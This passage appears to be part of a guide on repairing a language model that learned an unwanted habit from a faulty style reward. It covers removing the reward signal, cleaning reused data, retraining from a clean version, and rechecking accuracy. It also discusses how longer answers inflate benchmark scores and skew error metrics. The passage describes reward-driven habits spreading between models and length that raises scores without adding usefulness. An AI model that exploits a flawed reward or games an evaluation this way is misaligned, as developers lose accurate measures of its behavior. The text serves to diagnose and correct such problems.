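**1. The developer should first remove the signal or lower its weight**, because a faulty reward will teach the habit again to any model trained on it. A lower weight is enough if the comparison of rewards shows that the combined reward would then stop favoring the habit. If the developer can't tell what the style classifier is responding to, removing the signal is safer. The developer should also check which other models are already training on the signal, since GPT-5.5 picked up the habit that way.

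**2. Cleaning the reused data.** The search should cover fine-tuning examples, preference data and anything used to train a classifier or reward model. Zhang and colleagues found that even a few hundred biased pairs can bias a reward model, so the search has to be thorough. People should read a sample before deleting anything, or they will also remove answers that mention frogs for good reason. A word filter won't find missing hedges, so for that problem it may be better to replace the answers with new ones from a model that never received the reward.

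**3. Retraining from a version without the habit.** If retraining started from the faulty model, that model would become the reference policy, and the KL penalty would discourage moving away from the habit. If the budget allows, the developer can train four small models, one for each combination of reward (with or without the faulty one) and data (original or cleaned). This would show whether the reward, the data or both caused the habit, which OpenAI's account of the goblins doesn't settle.

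**4. The developer should rerun the accuracy and calibration checks**, comparing the repaired model with both the faulty one and a model trained at zero style weight. Some test prompts should include the personality instructions and some should not, because mentions of goblins spread from one kind of prompt to the other. It's also worth counting other off-target features, since one bias can replace another.

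If the repair changes the length of answers, the scores need to be interpreted carefully. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) notes that longer answers can raise scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, without being more useful, so the company adjusts the scores for length. GPT-5.2 Instant's answers were about 420 characters longer on average than GPT-5.3 Instant's, and it scored 3.6 points higher before the adjustment but 1 point higher after it.

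Length also affects how often answers contain factual errors. For three sets of difficult prompts, including conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, OpenAI reports both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 64% of answers with 20 claims contain an error, compared with about 40% of answers with 10 claims. A developer who looked only at the share of answers with an error could mistake shorter answers for more accurate ones.
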